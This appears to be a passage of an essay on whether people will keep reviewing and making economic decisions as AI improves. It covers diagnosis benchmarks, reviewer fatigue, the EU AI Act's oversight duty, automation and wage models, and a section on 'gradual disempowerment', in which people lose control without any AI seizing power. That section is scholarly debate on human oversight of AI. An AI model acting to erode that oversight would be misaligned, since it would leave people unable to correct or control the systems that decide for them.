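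Microsoft's study, which appeared in Science on 22 October 2026, found a wider gap. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the method. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what they ask for. If the original file lacks a test, this model makes up a plausible result, because a blank answer would give away that the test was irrelevant. Another model scores the diagnosis on a scale that physicians wrote.

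| Accuracy | AI system | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| 304 complex cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These figures come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The study compared the system with individual generalists, who would probably call in specialists on a real case this difficult. It did not test doctors working with the AI. Microsoft plans a study with a Boston hospital, but that too will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

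The scores do show how hard a reviewer's job would be. Suppose physicians with references are as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when it is right. In 100 complex cases, they would correctly diagnose 6 of the 17 the AI got wrong and misdiagnose 53 of the 83 it got right. A physician who overruled the AI only in those 6 cases would raise accuracy to 89 per cent, but one who always trusted their own opinion would lower it to 36 per cent. The possible gain may be smaller if physicians and the AI struggle with the same rare diseases. It may be larger in a hospital, where a physician can examine the patient and notice things that are not in the file.

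### Checking only the end of a chain

In all these experiments, a person sees the output of one decision. When AI performs several steps in a row, as in the data scientist's report, the person checks only the last one. In the theory of Demirer and colleagues, AI works unsupervised only inside such a chain, because a step it performs outside a chain always needs a human check.

Human checks can therefore disappear several at a time. While AI is unreliable, a small improvement may not change how a firm organises the work. Once AI passes a certain level of reliability, a longer chain of AI steps becomes worthwhile, and people stop checking several of the steps. In the long run, the firm may also replace the skilled workers who performed the steps with a less skilled worker who only checks the result.

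Canale's benchmark shows how quickly errors accumulate over a series of reviews. AI models reviewed 300 invented company projects, each of which needed an average of five or six specialist reviews on matters such as security and contracts. The best model handled 95 per cent of individual reviews correctly but only 77 per cent of projects without a mistake. For another model, the figures were 83 and 42 per cent. Real documents could be harder, because the models had the relevant facts and rules in a structured form, and an ordinary program that applied those rules got every review right.

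In the model of chained tasks, workers repeat a failed step until it succeeds. This relies on the strong assumption that they can recognise a failure when they see the result. Suppose AI does three steps, each correct 95 per cent of the time, and a person corrects any errors they catch before approving each result. If they check every step and catch 90 per cent of errors, about 1.5 per cent of results are still wrong. If they see only the final step, and catch 90 per cent of the errors made there but 30 per cent of those made earlier, about 7 per cent are wrong.

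In *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, an earlier draft, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025) expected the human role to shrink "to asking and judging" as AI becomes highly capable. They did not think this role had to be poorly paid. Their example is the music producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability and that artists pay him for his confidence in his taste. This arrangement suits music because a producer can hear whether a song works, whereas a manager cannot tell from reading a polished report that the analysis left out half the customers.

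### Reviewers who rarely see an error

People find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A more accurate machine makes fewer errors, so its reviewer is also looking for something rare.

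Reviewers' skills may also fade. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, in *Ironies of Automation*, that automating routine work leaves people to monitor the machine and take over in the hardest situations, while depriving them of the practice they need to do so. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported possible evidence of this from four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall.

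An inattentive reviewer usually accepts too many of the machine's decisions. In the loan example, an officer who accepted every decision by the better machine would overturn no correct ones, which would avoid the harm in the table's last row, but the officer would also miss the four corrections. The review would take time without improving any decisions.

Airports counter this by having their scanners insert pictures of weapons into some images of real bags. This keeps screeners alert and lets airports measure how many threats they miss. A lender or hospital could similarly plant known errors among a machine's outputs. It could then estimate c, but only for the kinds of error it planted. To estimate f, it would also have to find out how the overridden cases turned out, which is difficult when a reviewer refuses a loan the machine approved, because there is no repayment record to check.

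### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include software for judging whether a person is creditworthy. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

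The duty does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Having someone watch a lending system who can intervene may be enough, so people could still make a very small share of the decisions. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, a stricter rule normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The rules for high-risk systems, including the oversight duty, do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but Parliament and the Council of member states postponed them that summer. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (last updated in October 2026), lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses named in the Act, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay does not change the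 oversight duty for the named uses.

One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. By October they had published only one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendment only gave companies more time. People who think the Act demands too little could make the same complaint, since an extra 16 months does not settle how to prove that oversight works.

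### Reviewers who take the blame

A company can formally meet a requirement for human review while giving the reviewer no time to think. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped to pay doctors faster for routine care. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors contributed almost nothing to these decisions.

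The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a nominal reviewer with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the company that designed it.

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car illustrates part of this criticism. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a programme on her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She could have braked, but Uber had previously cut the number of people in its test cars from two to one, and federal investigators criticised the company for doing too little about drivers who stop paying attention when automation usually works.

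Punishing reviewers gives them a reason to be careful, but not more time, information or authority. It may also make their decisions worse. A reviewer who expects blame for overriding the machine, but not for agreeing with it, has reason to accept an output they believe is wrong. A reviewer who is instead blamed for approving applicants has reason to refuse borderline ones who would have repaid. California's three conditions for human involvement cover the reviewer's knowledge, the information they consider and their authority, but do not set a minimum time per case or require a company to record whether overrides turned out to be right.

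## Whether the same forces keep people in economic decisions as AI improves

Better machines leave human reviewers with less to add. People might still keep a role in lending, pricing and investment decisions for the reasons that preserved jobs in the eight cases. But the machines in those cases did a narrow range of work, and people moved to tasks the machines could not do. People may have no such tasks to move to if a system can do most mental work, including tasks that did not exist when its developers built it.

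Rising demand protects jobs only while each sale takes some human time, and a fully automated decision takes none. People would also have fewer tasks to move to, because one system could handle both the difficult reconciliations left to accounting clerks and the selling left to tellers.

Jobs whose tasks are hard to separate also become less secure. If a machine can handle both routine and difficult customer service calls, no calls need to go to a person. Workers gain from concentrating on their remaining tasks, as in the O-ring model, only while they have some left.

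Speed removed people from share trading, and it could also matter in mortgages if software acts for the home buyer. If the software asks 50 lenders for offers and accepts the best one within a minute, a lender whose underwriter needs an hour will rarely make a loan, however good the underwriter is. The software would also make it easier for customers to do without a bank's staff.

A law that requires a human decision still binds firms as AI improves, but they lose more by obeying it because they give up a cheaper or better decision each time. Regulators would also find such a law harder to defend if human involvement made decisions worse.

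### Weak links

A restaurant with unlimited free food still cannot serve more guests than it can seat. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the whole economy. They call the tasks that limit everything else "weak links" and argue that people will remain valuable as long as they do some of these tasks.

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Then

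new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. Automating it perfectly would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. They assume a share of one third for mental work as a whole. The table shows how much the result depends on σ at that share.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output after perfectly automating a third of the economy |
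|---|---|
| 0.3 | up by nearly a fifth |
| 0.5 | up by half |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times as high |
| 0.9 | 38 times as high |
| 1 or more | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

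The long-run result for workers depends on those last tasks. If people keep 3 per cent of tasks forever, labour's share of income eventually approaches 100 per cent, because machine work becomes almost free and nearly all spending goes on the tasks people do. If machines can do every task, labour's share falls to zero. In the slower simulation, economic growth follows almost the same path in both cases for 75 years, so people could not tell from growth figures which outcome to expect.

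These simulations rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call heroic. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. It predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones.

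Weak links protect people's income better than they protect people's role in decisions. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people may still comfort a confused patient with dementia at night, rewire old buildings, run kindergarten classes, play professional sport and negotiate delicate business deals. Only the last of these is an economically central decision. Workers could therefore earn most of the income while software decides who can borrow.

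Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example closer to decision-making, in which a computer can do a calculation very quickly but people must still choose the calculation and the hypothesis to test. TasteVal weakens this example, because a model there chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. People still have an advantage in judging which research is worth doing, but that is a smaller part of science than Jones's example implies.

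### New tasks, human company and physical work

About 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that had not existed in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson. They reject the idea that there is a fixed amount of expertise for people to master and machines to take over. Flight created work for aircraft crews, and television created work for actors, though neither job replaced an older one task for task.

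However, people kept new tasks for a long time partly because programmers could automate a task only by writing explicit rules for it. Many skills, such as recognising a face, are hard to put into rules, even for people who have them. Autor and Thompson accept that AI has arguably overcome this obstacle because it learns from examples. History is therefore good evidence that new tasks will appear, but weaker evidence that people will keep them for long.

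AI needs examples of a new task, which at first come from people doing it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this process, in which workers in effect train their own replacements. Automation can be fast at first, but the last tasks take a long time if the stock of machines stays fixed. In that case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, it would drop from 10 per cent after 10 years to 5 per cent after 20 and 1 per cent after 100. Data from one task can also help machines with related tasks, most obviously through general-purpose AI, which makes full automation more likely.

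Customers may also want a person however well a machine performs. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion* that sports fans pay to watch human effort. They add that people spend more on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer, which could support jobs in those services. The economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that the preference for a person is so strong, and asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist knew them perfectly and was always available.

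Whether the same forces keep people in economic decisions probably depends on the service. Borrowers rarely care whether a person set their interest rate, and shoppers rarely ask who priced their groceries. Demand for human company is more likely to preserve the jobs of advisers who explain mortgages than those of underwriters who approve them.

Physical work could keep people employed for longer. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking through a cluttered room, can take far more computing than tasks they find hard, such as mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that mental and physical work each receive a fixed share of income. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers keep the physical share, which is half in Bara's example. If machines can do it, even at very high cost, labour's share eventually falls to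 zero.

In Bara's example, machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates mean little, because the example assumes the whole world starts with less computing than one H100 chip can do in a year. The order is more plausible, and it would leave people carrying out decisions that software makes, as many inventory clerks do.

### An advisory staff of about ten

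Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, from 2013 to early 2017, when it had about 35 staff. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. This is a thought experiment, since nobody has cut the staff. Many of Furman's friends and former colleagues disliked an earlier version of the claim.

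Furman had also worked at the council as a junior economist in the 1990s, tracking data and drafting memos, reports and speeches. He thinks AI could do 95 per cent of that job under the direction of senior staff. The remaining 5 per cent was errands, such as finding the chair a new tie after a spill. The chair's job is safer because it consists mostly of briefing the president, testifying to Congress, giving speeches and arguing with other economists. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another group of White House advisers, may be safer than senior economists at Furman's council because they spend more time running meetings and building coalitions.

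If each report now needs less than a third of the staff, the council would have to do three and a half times as much work to keep all 35 people busy. That is unlikely because a president has limited time for economic advice. The president would still make the final decisions, so the human share of them would stay the same. But AI would have more influence over those decisions because it would do most of the analysis behind the advice.

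The ten remaining people are useful largely because those they must persuade want to deal with a person. If members of Congress and other agencies used AI to assess proposals and negotiate with each other, fewer of those meetings would be necessary. Furman's example is therefore stronger evidence of what AI leaves to people now than of what it will leave to them when everyone they deal with also relies on AI.

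### If computers can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI developers learn how to do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that the world's computing capacity keeps growing without limit. Restrepo, who wrote the earlier work on displacement and reinstatement with Acemoglu, is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. Restrepo's examples of bottlenecks include producing food and energy, advancing science and making decisions. Hospitality, crafts and court judgments may be supplementary.

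In the long run, computers do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people made investment decisions, the supply of those decisions would stay the same while growing computing power let the economy produce more and more of everything else. Each extra decision would become more valuable until it was worth using computers to make it. People may keep doing supplementary work because the computing needed to replace them is more useful elsewhere.

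If all work is a bottleneck, total output eventually becomes

output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the amount of computing, H is the amount it would take to reproduce everything workers do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker's wage equals the value of the computing needed to replace them. An employer will not pay more, because it could buy the computing instead. Competition stops it from paying much less, because each worker frees computing for other uses.

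Wages therefore stop rising once A and H stabilise, even though output continues to grow with Q. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If H is 100 and Q grows from 100 to 9,900, total wages do not change but labour's share falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Workers who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, so supplementary work cannot bring rising wages either.

The human share of decisions could fall in the same way. If people kept making the same number of decisions while computers made more and more, their share would approach zero even if everyone still had a job.

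This could take a long time, even once AI can do all human work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. By those figures, the brains of eight billion people perform 8,000 to 8 million times as many operations as the computers. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain performs, and computing capacity doubled every year, it would take 13 to 23 years for computers to earn as much as people. More efficient AI would shorten that time.

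### Whether workers would gain

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Any group of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy would not pay them less for working outside the zone. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete for other scarce resources, such as land and energy.

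Thompson and colleagues object that the argument compares full automation with no automation, when today's economy is already partly automated. Some workers now earn more because machines cannot do their tasks, and they could lose that advantage. Restrepo's own model allows for this loss. Wages for a skill drop suddenly if AI ability limits automation and a system becomes able to do the last task that requires the skill, but they change gradually if computing is scarce. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to keep workers from receiving the full value of their work.

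Korinek and Suh (2024) are more pessimistic about wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. In their model, machines learn simpler tasks before more complex ones. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. But if there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. This takes 20 years in one of their scenarios and five in another.

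Wages can also fall before machines can do every task, if automation pushes people into the remaining tasks faster than investment raises demand for those tasks. Korinek and Suh find that automating research could raise everyone's income, while shortages of resources that nobody can produce would make the fall in wages worse. The wage collapse they describe does not necessarily contradict Restrepo's lower limit on wages, because that limit is the wage level of an economy without computers, and wages can fall far below today's level before reaching it.

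### What the models disagree about

These models give very different results mainly because they make different assumptions about the hardest tasks.

| Model | Assumption about the hardest tasks | Long-run result for labour |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, permanent weak links | Machines can never do 3% of tasks | Share of income approaches 100% |
| Jones and Tonetti, full automation | Machines can eventually do every task | Share of income approaches zero |
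| Restrepo | Computers can do every task at a finite cost | Wages level off and share approaches zero |
| Bara | Machines can never do some essential physical work | Labour keeps a fixed share |
| Korinek and Suh | Human tasks may or may not have a limit in complexity | Wages collapse if they do, and may rise forever if they don't |

A low elasticity of substitution makes workers valuable as long as only they can do an essential task, but it also increases the reward for automating that task, so it does not by itself protect them. In the basic version of Farboodi and colleagues' model, tasks that depend strongly on each other lead to full automation and stagnant wages, because the economy has to keep doing the tasks that machines do badly, which generates the data machines need to improve. If tasks can easily replace each other, firms may concentrate on those that machines already do well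 and leave the rest to people, whose wages then keep growing.

The cost of computing determines how long people remain cheaper than machines. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in processor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. Better algorithms have since made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have.

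Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks that involve interpreting images, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate comes from research on systems designed for particular tasks. General-purpose models are already much cheaper than experts for some work, such as choosing experiments in TasteVal. High computing costs could still delay automation, but they are a weak reason to expect people to keep making decisions about loans or prices, which take much less computing than controlling a robot.

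### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose influence over what the economy does, as well as wages and their share of income. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss of influence could happen without any AI system seizing power. They assume that AI will do most work better and more cheaply than people, and that organisations that keep people in charge of decisions will be at a competitive disadvantage. A company that waits for its managers to discuss each investment may lose business to one that lets AI decide immediately.

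Another premise of the argument is that institutions serve people partly because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it can raise most of its money from data centres, that reason weakens, and a strike no longer threatens the economy. Companies and governments could gradually stop serving human interests while still working efficiently. Changes in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce each other, because people with less economic influence would find it harder to defend their political influence.

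Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, as if people would notice they were losing control and not organise against it. Jedlička expects protests, political conflict and different policies in different countries, some of which could begin before the most advanced AI arrives, in anticipation of it.

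The eight cases partly support Jedlička. Pilots' unions have helped resist single-pilot airliners, and radiologists' organisations asked regulators to delay autonomous software. But these groups were organised, and the public could easily understand the danger they described. Few people protested when software began to set share prices. Resistance is therefore more likely to keep people in some visible decisions than in all the important ones.

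### Authority without doing the work

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people can lose their jobs without losing control of the economy. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and people will still own it. They could have AI invest their money, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Shareholders already control companies without making the daily decisions. In the same way, voters could choose a government's aims and regulators could set limits, while AI worked out how to meet both.

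This reply depends on AI being aligned, meaning that it does what the people in charge of it intend. If it is, they can ask it whether they are about to lose control and stop before they do. Competition might not prevent this, since only a few countries and companies lead in AI and they could agree on limits. By the reply's estimate, given without a calculation, a future in which aligned AI leaves everyone powerless is about a tenth as likely as one in which a few people hold extreme power or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. Another argument in the reply is that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent.

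Even if the reply is right, the people protected are mostly those who own a lot or hold high office. Most people depend on their wages, and a government that no longer needs their work might also ignore their votes. This point is conceded in the reply, which describes the concentration of power in a few hands as the more likely danger.

People can also keep formal authority after losing control. The British tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king does not decide how to spend the taxes. Owners could similarly keep their titles while AI systems made choices that the owners could not understand or reverse. The comparison is imperfect because British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not through a slow change that nobody noticed.

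People can therefore have authority without doing the work, but they need more than legal ownership. They must be able to find out what a system has done, judge whether it served their aims, and replace it without losing the services they depend on. Lenders that use Freddie Mac's software already have a mild version of this problem because they can reject its advice but cannot see its formula. Even if this arrangement worked well, the share of decisions made by people could fall almost to zero.

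### Two scenarios for human expertise

Autor and Thompson describe two possible futures without saying which is more likely. In the first, AI creates kinds of work nobody can yet imagine, just as few farmers in 1900 could have imagined a software engineer. People might guide AI systems, interpret their results, or decide which problems the systems should solve. The main difficulty is that new jobs often go to people other than those who lost the old ones. This future requires people to remain better or cheaper than AI at enough of the new tasks.

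In the second, AI does everything better and more cheaply, and human labour is no longer scarce. Seaside land and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to trade for them. Workers now receive about 60 per cent of the value that rich economies produce. Autor and Thompson fear that democracy might not survive if most citizens appeared to be claimants who contributed nothing. A sharp fall in workers' share could cause a political crisis even while many people still had jobs.

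One proposal, universal basic capital, would give everyone a share of productive assets from birth. Unlike a basic income, it would make people owners, so more of them would have the kind of authority described in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. But governments would still have to enforce people's ownership, and small shareholders have little say in what a company does.

### When this might happen

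Forecasts of AI's progress differ by about two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, expect AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates for less demanding milestones. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports the forecast of Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that of another founder.

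| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if it happens this century |
| Median superforecaster | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human mental abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028, with a probability of 65% |
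| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher (a goal) | By March 2028 |

Developers know more about their unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. The outside forecasters use a stricter test, which AI fails if there is even one occupation it can't do. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but are less certain about 2040 and 2050. Their forecast is compatible with the developers' dates, because employers may need years to reorganise their work around a new system.

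Software can take over a particular economic decision without reaching any of these milestones, as happened with mortgage approval and share trading. People could therefore lose most lending and pricing decisions well before AI can do every job. Adoption may take much longer than the technology requires, as it did at the telephone exchanges.
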